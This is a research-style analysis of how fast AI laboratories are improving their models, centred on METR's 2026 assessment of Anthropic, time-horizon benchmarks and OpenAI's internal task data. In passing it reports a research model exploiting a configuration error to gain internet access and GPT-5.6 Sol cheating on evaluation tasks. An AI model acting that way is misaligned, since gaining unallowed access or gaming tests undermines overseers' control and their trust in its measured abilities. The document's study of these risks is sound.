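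Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review and release what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. With that elasticity and equal weights, the formula used earlier for labour and chips implies that unlimited AI would raise a stage's output by only 26%.

The number of releases is an imperfect measure, since a developer might put more new features into each one. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in their total use. They couldn't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them.

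We can learn less about AI laboratories from these two studies than the percentages suggest. An experiment inside an AI company doesn't need to be discovered by customers, and code that researchers will run once doesn't need the polish of a public release. AI companies also use more capable models, and use them much more. By April 2026, developers at the firm that He and colleagues studied were each spending $856 a month on their main AI tool, or roughly $40 per working day. That August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. But a laboratory's later stages include large experiments and long training runs, which may be harder to speed up than a software release. Gains probably also shrink between a task and a finished product at AI laboratories, but the figures of 2.09 times and 30% don't carry over.

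A survey of technical staff by METR (2026) found a similar gap between speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. These are self-reports, so both figures may be too high.

Human review is already weakening at the leading AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he "barely" looks at raw code any more. They also cite the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, who describes a development process in which people step in only for exceptions. Less review speeds up work in the short term but can slow it later. If nobody notices a flaw before it affects a trained model, the company may have to train the model again.

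Bodkin and colleagues propose reversing the trend with independent audits in which researchers must explain their work without AI's help. They would stop development of any part that nobody responsible for it understands. Such a rule would make human understanding a limit on the pace of research. As far as they know, no company has made one a condition for continuing development.

### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

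Lambert combines several of these limits into an argument against a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI models have become central to building their successors, and he predicts at least a year of rapid progress. But he argues that a fast takeoff requires a loop that keeps running by itself, produces a bigger improvement each time and loses no efficiency. He expects friction to prevent this and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

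One source of friction is that AI can automate only a narrow range of research. Another is that adding more agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher who gives three or four agents separate tasks gains a lot, but few people can usefully direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 good tasks a day. Agents that run on the same model also tend to try the same solutions. The third is company politics. Managers have to divide scarce chips between research and customers, and Lambert doubts that they would let AI use billions of dollars' worth of computing power without supervision. He has since added that companies preparing to go public may be unable to keep devoting the same share of their chips to research.

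Lambert also expects AI to make the cycle of designing and running experiments ten times faster in the near future, but he doesn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and building intuition. Much of science consists of people explaining results to one another and agreeing on standards, and better tools help only a little with that.

The best reply to Lambert is that losses at each step don't necessarily stop a loop from accelerating. Davidson and Houlden's model already includes heavy losses from parallel work, yet progress still accelerates if r is above 1. Lambert therefore needs a stronger claim, either that additional agents eventually contribute almost nothing or that ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. He does say that the benefit of more agents will reach a strict limit, as Trammell argues for researchers in general, but he has no measurements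 from a lab of where that limit is.

Lambert's other points are easier to answer. A person may be unable to manage 300 agents, but an AI manager might be able to. Lambert expects AI to run into this problem too, and it may, but AI's planning has been improving along with its coding. He also says the friction from politics is not substantial. If AI researchers quickly reduced the computing power needed to run models, the company would save more computing power than they used, and its managers would have good reason to give them more.

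Lambert predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, so the acceleration METR found at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter. Suddenly running thousands of agents could raise the pace of progress once, after which it would level off, and he warns against confusing this with improvement that feeds on itself. He says he would take a less predictable takeoff more seriously if there were fundamental breakthroughs that required imagination, but he is very unsure whether the companies have already made some in private.

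### Deliberate pauses

AI companies can also choose to slow down, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. The first pause followed a July security incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. There was also early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

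In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the company's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

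Together, the two pauses lasted 25 days. Even if they had stopped all progress at OpenAI, a milestone one year away would have slipped by less than a month. The lasting precautions could slow progress more. OpenAI said that stricter security had caused significant delays to its research, and in August many projects had yet to move to safer systems. Monitoring also added an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored AI activity. That increase is small compared with the growth in chips, since a company whose computing power grows fourfold a year makes up for it in about seven weeks.

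Anthropic paused some of its training in 2026 too, yet its models improved faster than before. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay on 12 September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. METR was midway through its investigation at the time and later found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. In November, Christiano called for a pause until AI alignment and security are in much better shape.

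Some proposals would slow the feedback loop directly. Bodkin and colleagues describe one from Lifland and others that would cap the computing power companies use to make AI more capable and make them wait before using a new model for AI research. A three-month wait would add three months to each cycle, however quickly AI did the research.

Most short forecasts leave all this out. Forethought, for instance, describes what would happen "by default", with each company pursuing its own short-term interests and nothing in society slowing it down. It does so to warn people while they can still change course. A forecast that counted on a successful slowdown would make the danger look smaller and might weaken the case for slowing down. Another, more practical reason is that evidence about algorithms and chips is little help in predicting what governments will do.

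The exclusion can greatly change the probability of reaching a milestone by a given date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. If the two are independent, the chance that it arrives by then is 35%. But governments and companies are more likely to slow development if AI is visibly advancing fast. If the chance of a slowdown is 50% in the cases where the milestone would otherwise arrive in time, the overall chance falls to 25%.

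A pause can delay a takeoff without slowing it. If companies stopped training for a year but kept buying chips, they would restart with several times as much computing power, and AI could then improve faster than it would have without the pause. A slowdown that also limited chips, or that continued after AI could do most of the research, would be more likely to slow the takeoff.

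## METR's measurement of the speed-up at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They asked whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI's own help. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the pace of progress had probably about doubled. Several forecasters then brought their dates forward.

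### How METR studied the company

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic supplied, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models and sample tasks with the amounts AI agents spent on them. METR also saw figures on training compute, headcount and algorithmic efficiency, counts of code changes, staff surveys, and internal documents about research AI had done by itself. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

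Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believes to be the company's best informed on the subject, collected data and helped with the analysis. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past. There was no version of the company without AI to compare it with, so METR had to infer the cause of any acceleration from what else had changed at the company and what had not.

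### The main findings

METR's central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

After weighing this result with the other evidence they had seen, most of the METR staff on the project believed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed among themselves, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a judgement, whereas the confidence interval covers only statistical uncertainty in the index, not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

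METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Most of AI's contribution still came from assisting human researchers.

The result surprised people who had studied the question closely. METR had reasoned that research has diminishing returns and that progress depends on growing computing power, so a clear acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result and thought others should have seen it coming.

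### How two slopes give one number

An acceleration factor is the slope of one trend line divided by the slope of another. Suppose a company's best model scored 100 on an index in March 2024, 119 in October 2025 and 142 in October 2026. The score rose by 19 points in the first 19 months, or 1 point a month, and by 23 points in the next 12 months, or 1.92 points a month. Dividing 1.92 by 1 gives an acceleration factor of 1.9.

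These scores are invented, but they show how small changes in the data affect the factor.

| Change to the example | Earlier slope (points a month) | Later slope | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.9 |
| March 2024 score 3 points lower | 1.16 | 1.92 | 1.7 |
| October 2025 score 3 points higher | 1.16 | 1.67 | 1.4 |
| October 2025 score 3 points lower | 0.84 | 2.17 | 2.6 |
| October 2026 score 3 points lower | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.7 |

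The score in the middle matters most because it affects both slopes in opposite directions. If the October 2025 model's score was too low, Anthropic progressed faster before that date and more slowly after it than the scores indicate. A real analysis fits lines through many models, so an error in one score matters less, but Anthropic had only a year of data after October 2025. Three of its newest models, which The Indian Express lists under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026, and points bunched at the end of a short trend line strongly affect its slope.

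The choice of models also affected METR's actual estimate. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card, or technical report, for its model Haiku 5.5. METR said its figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. Analysts also have to choose which public models to include. When Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated, it prepared the data in four ways. In one version, it kept only models that beat every earlier model. In another, it kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and left out minor variants.

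Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across alternative analyses. All of these figures imply some acceleration, but 1.1 times would be too small to matter much, while 2.9 times would mean almost three years of progress in one year.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the wider comparison less reliable. At 1.4, a year would bring about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace, instead of 23.

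The start date also matters, because a single average can hide very different histories. In the invented example, the score might have risen by 1 point a month throughout the last year, plus a one-time jump of 11 points from a single model. Or it might have risen at 1.3 times the old pace for six months and 2.5 times for the next six. Both histories average 1.9 times the old pace over the year. If the latest underlying pace continued, the score would rise by 12 points over the next year in the first case and 30 in the second.

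There was some support for the single jump. In May 2026 Todd noted that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, seemed to be ahead of the trend in coding, but he thought this might be a fluke or might reflect Anthropic catching up after being behind on Epoch's index. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-off step and that the pace hadn't changed. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper line. That is reasonable, but the case for a lasting acceleration then depends on a few models that outsiders can't test. METR has since published a separate evaluation of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are also becoming harder to measure.

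The last choice is which benchmarks to include. For example, an index could be a simple average of coding scores and scores on everything else, both of which had been rising equally fast. If progress in coding became three times as fast and progress elsewhere slowed to 0.8 times its old pace, the index would rise 1.9 times as fast as before. A reader would be badly wrong to take this for an acceleration of AI in general, because progress outside coding would have slowed.

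### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR attributed only part of the doubling in Anthropic's research pace to AI, though people often quote its estimate as if AI had caused all of it. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI's additional help, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. With the same 80% share, AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.2 if it had risen only to 1.3, and by about 2.1 if it had tripled.

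The 80% share is also far less certain than the slopes. METR called it a guess, and thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, with AI's share growing since then. This makes the index harder to use as a measure of the feedback loop, because the later trend line starts in October 2025 and so includes the months when other causes mattered most.

METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so the additional progress must have come from elsewhere. Anthropic's training compute still kept growing, and presumably kept improving its models. In May, Todd had suggested an unusually large increase in training compute as another explanation for Mythos, since the model cost about five times as much to use. Such an increase would have brought forward progress that would otherwise have come later, because a company can't repeat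 it every year. METR's finding makes that explanation much less likely for the year as a whole.

It also implies that software improved extraordinarily fast. Suppose Anthropic's score had been rising by 14 points a year, like Epoch's index for the whole industry, and that half of this came from software. At Whitfill and Cunningham's figure of 4.5 points per doubling, algorithms would have become about three times as efficient each year. Growth at 1.9 times the old pace would add another 12.6 points a year. If computing power contributed no more than before, software would have to contribute nearly 20 points a year, and algorithms would have to become about 20 times as efficient each year.

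Anthropic's index may use a different scale, so this is only a rough illustration. A proponent could take the jump from threefold to 20-fold as a sign of how much AI is already helping. A sceptic could reply that such a jump is hard to believe, and that Anthropic has more likely become better at training models for the kinds of tasks in the index. Better training data for those tasks would raise the scores without making algorithms better in general. Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency could help to show which explanation is right, but METR had access to them and outsiders don't.

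### Why METR gave little weight to staff's own estimates

The 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October is much larger than anything the index shows. The figure came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

According to Infobae, METR considers these answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because an individual's productivity is not the same as the company's. To answer properly, staff would have to imagine how long a month's work would have taken without AI, including tasks they would never have attempted without it. Someone who used AI to build five tools that nobody needed might honestly count all five as part of that work.

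METR had objected to such surveys before. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models, it concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing was flawed. Earlier METR research had also shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

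Controlled experiments could in principle settle the matter, but they have become hard to run. METR used data from early 2025 to compare experienced open-source developers working with and without AI, and found that AI made them about 20% slower. It began a larger experiment that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that by February 2026 many developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would tend to underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably record the time of developers who ran several agents at once.

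METR's staff disagree about what to infer from more objective data. Kwa (2026) estimates from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. He had to assume that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and he says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

The polls are consistent with a doubling of Anthropic's pace, as METR says, but they are also consistent with a much smaller or larger change. The increase from about six times to 12 times may be more informative than either number, if staff interpreted the question the same way both times. It suggests that the newest internal models help noticeably more than Mythos 5 did.

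### Reasons the estimate could be too high or too low

The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. According to an Associated Press story republished by NewsBreak, METR acknowledges that the acceleration might be limited to such tasks and might not extend to "messy" ones, which are harder to define. AI developers can train directly on gradable tasks, so progress on them should be fastest. Higher scores on them are also the weakest evidence of whether AI can choose a research direction or notice that an experiment has addressed the wrong question. OpenAI and Google have published less favourable data on how their AI systems perform on real research work.

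Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. If its pace before October 2025 was a quarter below normal, a true acceleration of 1.4 times would look like about 1.9 times. METR lists this as one reason its estimate may be too high, along with causes of progress other than AI. Slow earlier progress would also fit Todd's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up. A company that is catching up can improve rapidly for a while by adopting methods that others have already found, but it has to slow down once it reaches the front, unless it has become faster at making its own discoveries.

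METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too low. Some of the growth rates it examined had recently increased again, so a one-year average may understate the pace in October. AI may take over more research tasks and speed up progress further. Growth in the index has also sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become in practice.

The arguments on the two sides partly concern different periods. If the baseline was too slow or the set of tasks too narrow, the past acceleration was smaller than it seems. Automating more research would increase the future pace, whatever it has been so far. A forecaster could therefore believe that 1.9 overstates the past year's acceleration and still expect more than a doubling in the next year.

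METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, and it tentatively found that no bottleneck would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded from these findings that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, a bottleneck could stop the pace from rising further without preventing progress. A shortage of chips for experiments, for example, could hold the pace at twice the old one.

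### What Anthropic said about its own pace

Anthropic had published several estimates before METR's assessment appeared.

| Source | Speed-up | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 times | AI's effect on research, as of 15 July |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz | The model released on 22 September |
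| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Index growth, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, November | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Index growth, with those models |
| METR, November | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | Judgement from all the evidence |

Some of these figures describe AI's effect on research and others describe the growth of the index, whatever caused it, so they don't all measure the same thing over time. METR's figures imply that AI had made the pace about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic could therefore accept METR's estimate that the pace of its research had doubled and still say that AI had not doubled it.

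The August report is the most contentious of these because METR had read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a factor just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

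Anthropic's public wording was literally consistent with its central estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to the line. This mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide whether its models have crossed thresholds in its safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing after she read the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

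The risk report was also somewhat out of date when it came out, because it described the situation on 15 July, around the time Model 2 finished training and before Models 3 and 4 did. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anyone judging the company's pace by its public models in August would have missed this improvement.

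METR had also found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The November assessment describes something close to that case, with people still in charge of the research and progress about twice as fast.

METR also contributed to the Opus 5.5 system card, under terms that gave it less independence. It wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could then edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR (2026) wanted to know whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the development of Opus 5.5, and whether using the finished model would do so. It had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a version of a public contest to train a small language model as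 quickly as possible.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. Its agreement also allowed it to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

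METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own and Anthropic's researchers are very uncertain how to combine it. It concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Outsiders can check the published reasoning about the index, for example, but not the analysis of bottlenecks or the reasons for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

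Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on the day the assessment came out. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Competitors would then accelerate too, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He calls this a trade-off and says Anthropic is still assessing the pros and cons.

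Critics object that Anthropic decides both what is dangerous to publish and what the public may know about its conduct. Brinsa complains that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that he had to leave Anthropic largely out of his analysis because it has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report. He wants the US Congress to see the full version and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

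McCandlish's argument is strongest for details of training methods, which a competitor could copy. It is weaker for totals, such as how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown or how much of the progress Anthropic attributes to AI. These would show a competitor that a speed-up is possible, which METR's published conclusions already do, but not how to achieve one. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. This interest doesn't make the finding false, and METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate it, but it is a reason for someone else to check the evidence. A second group of experts, or legislators, could check the full report without giving competitors the roadmap McCandlish fears.

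Later assessments may be easier to check. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have much the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish their findings without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. McCandlish says that the study of acceleration began well before this arrangement and is separate from it. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the thresholds in its safety policy.

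## What AI achieves on real research work

METR based its figure for Anthropic mainly on tasks that a program or another model can grade. Research is harder to grade, and AI looks much less capable in AI companies' records of their own work than on the best-known benchmark of long tasks.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then runs the model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the model's chance of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's speed, so a model with a two-hour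 horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

By this measure, progress has been very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. Doubling has been faster since 2024, but how much faster depends on the tasks used. When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, because the scores of some older models went down and those of some recent ones went up.

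In the original paper, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Which of the two matters depends on what happens when the model fails. If a person can see at once that an answer is wrong and try again, a 50% success rate is very useful. But if a project needs five tasks in a row and nobody checks the work in between, the chance that all five succeed is 3% at a 50% success rate and 33% at 80%.

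The 50% and 80% horizons can also grow at different rates. If a model fails only because tasks are long, its curve is steep and the two horizons are close together. If it also fails at some short tasks, because it misunderstood the request or a tool broke, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon.

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, and adds that METR had to guess how long people take more often for long tasks than for short ones. METR could say only that the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated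 on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons with a more flexible curve and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so the finding casts more doubt on the growth of 2023 and 2024 than on the growth since.

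METR published a new measurement by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing tests is part of METR's research, so the test-design result is better evidence about AI research than another coding score would be, though it covers a single kind of work and METR's staff were the only judges.

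### Naam's case against the benchmarks

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam accepted that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimated that the feedback loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". He saw no runaway acceleration in the data, even though AI was doing more of the work. He argued that progress gets harder and takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace. He added that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

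Naam estimates a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues, who found that research effort rises by at most 9% per index point, when 15% is needed. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, as Naam estimates, the gain on their scale would be only 1.5% to 3% per point. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, AI would then have multiplied research effort by about 1.3 to 1.6. METR's November figures imply that AI had multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, only slightly above that range. Naam's estimate could therefore be roughly right even if Anthropic's pace has doubled. But his figure, like the 9%, would be an average, and the latest points may be worth more.

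In November, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* discussed the length of tasks that AI can do. METR's old task suite could no longer measure the best models, so forecasters had begun extrapolating from the capabilities index, on which a gain of about five points had corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

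Naam compared such extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's published data on AI's work inside each company. By his calculation, AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, or roughly six to nine hours. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high. He added that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Google has published data for only one period, so the claim about growth depends on OpenAI's data alone.

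Naam thinks much of the acceleration in METR's finding about Anthropic came from the company catching up with the frontier. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

### What OpenAI's records measure

In its November update, OpenAI reported that coding agents used by its researchers completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. On four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. An AI classifier estimated the task lengths and whether the agent succeeded in each session, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

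The rates varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The low rates for code are surprising because benchmarks show AI at its best in coding. But code for an AI company's own systems has to work with much other software, while METR's tasks are mostly self-contained.

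These figures allow a rough check of Naam's claim about growth. The table uses a curve like METR's, fitted to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with the shorter tasks counted as 2.8 hours long and the longer ones as 5.7 hours.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 2.2 hours | About 16 minutes |
| Growth in seven months | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |

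At 80% success, the horizon hardly grew and at this rate would take more than a year and a half to double. At 50% success, it doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as the benchmark trend. Naam and a proponent could each find support in the same data. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. They also depend on the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents in March and October being equally hard for their length.

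OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If researchers handed over messier work in October, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. But researchers presumably keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the rates would be lower if agents had to do everything.

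Impossible requests affect the 80% horizon most. If one request in ten is too vague for anyone to complete, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for such requests and faulty tools, and says his conclusions hardly depend on the adjustment.

Proponents have a stronger reply, which is that METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the particular field may finish the same task up to ten times faster. A ten-hour task by METR's count could therefore take the researcher who assigns it one hour. Naam acknowledges this, and says that METR and AI 2027 expected such a gap but that he found a larger one. If the full tenfold difference applies, his gaps of 33 and 41 times shrink to about 3.3 and 4.1 times. At one doubling every four months, that is a delay of seven or eight months.

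Even with no such correction, growth at the benchmark's rate would close a 41-fold gap in less than two years. Naam's evidence on the current level is therefore a weaker argument against short timelines than his evidence on growth. If real work keeps improving as slowly as the 80% figures suggest, the benchmark will become steadily less useful for predicting when AI can do research unaided. Seven months of data from one company are too little to show that this will happen, especially since the company's models and its staff's habits both changed during that time.

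### The laboratories' claims

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

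The definition of an intern doesn't include a required success rate. If agents complete only 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks alone, they probably complete a smaller share of tasks that take several days. But human interns need direction too, so the claim is compatible with the low success rates. OpenAI also found that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, which suggests that researchers were still deciding what to investigate.

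Anthropic's claim that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August has a similar limit, because people still supervised that work. The company's figures for individual tasks are much higher than OpenAI's. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had clearly succeeded without corrections, and that grading needs an outside check. The two companies also sort tasks differently, Anthropic by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they would take, so we can't tell whether Claude was really twice as reliable.

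AI's results can depend heavily on the choice of task, even between two tests of nearly the same skill. In one of these tests, Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

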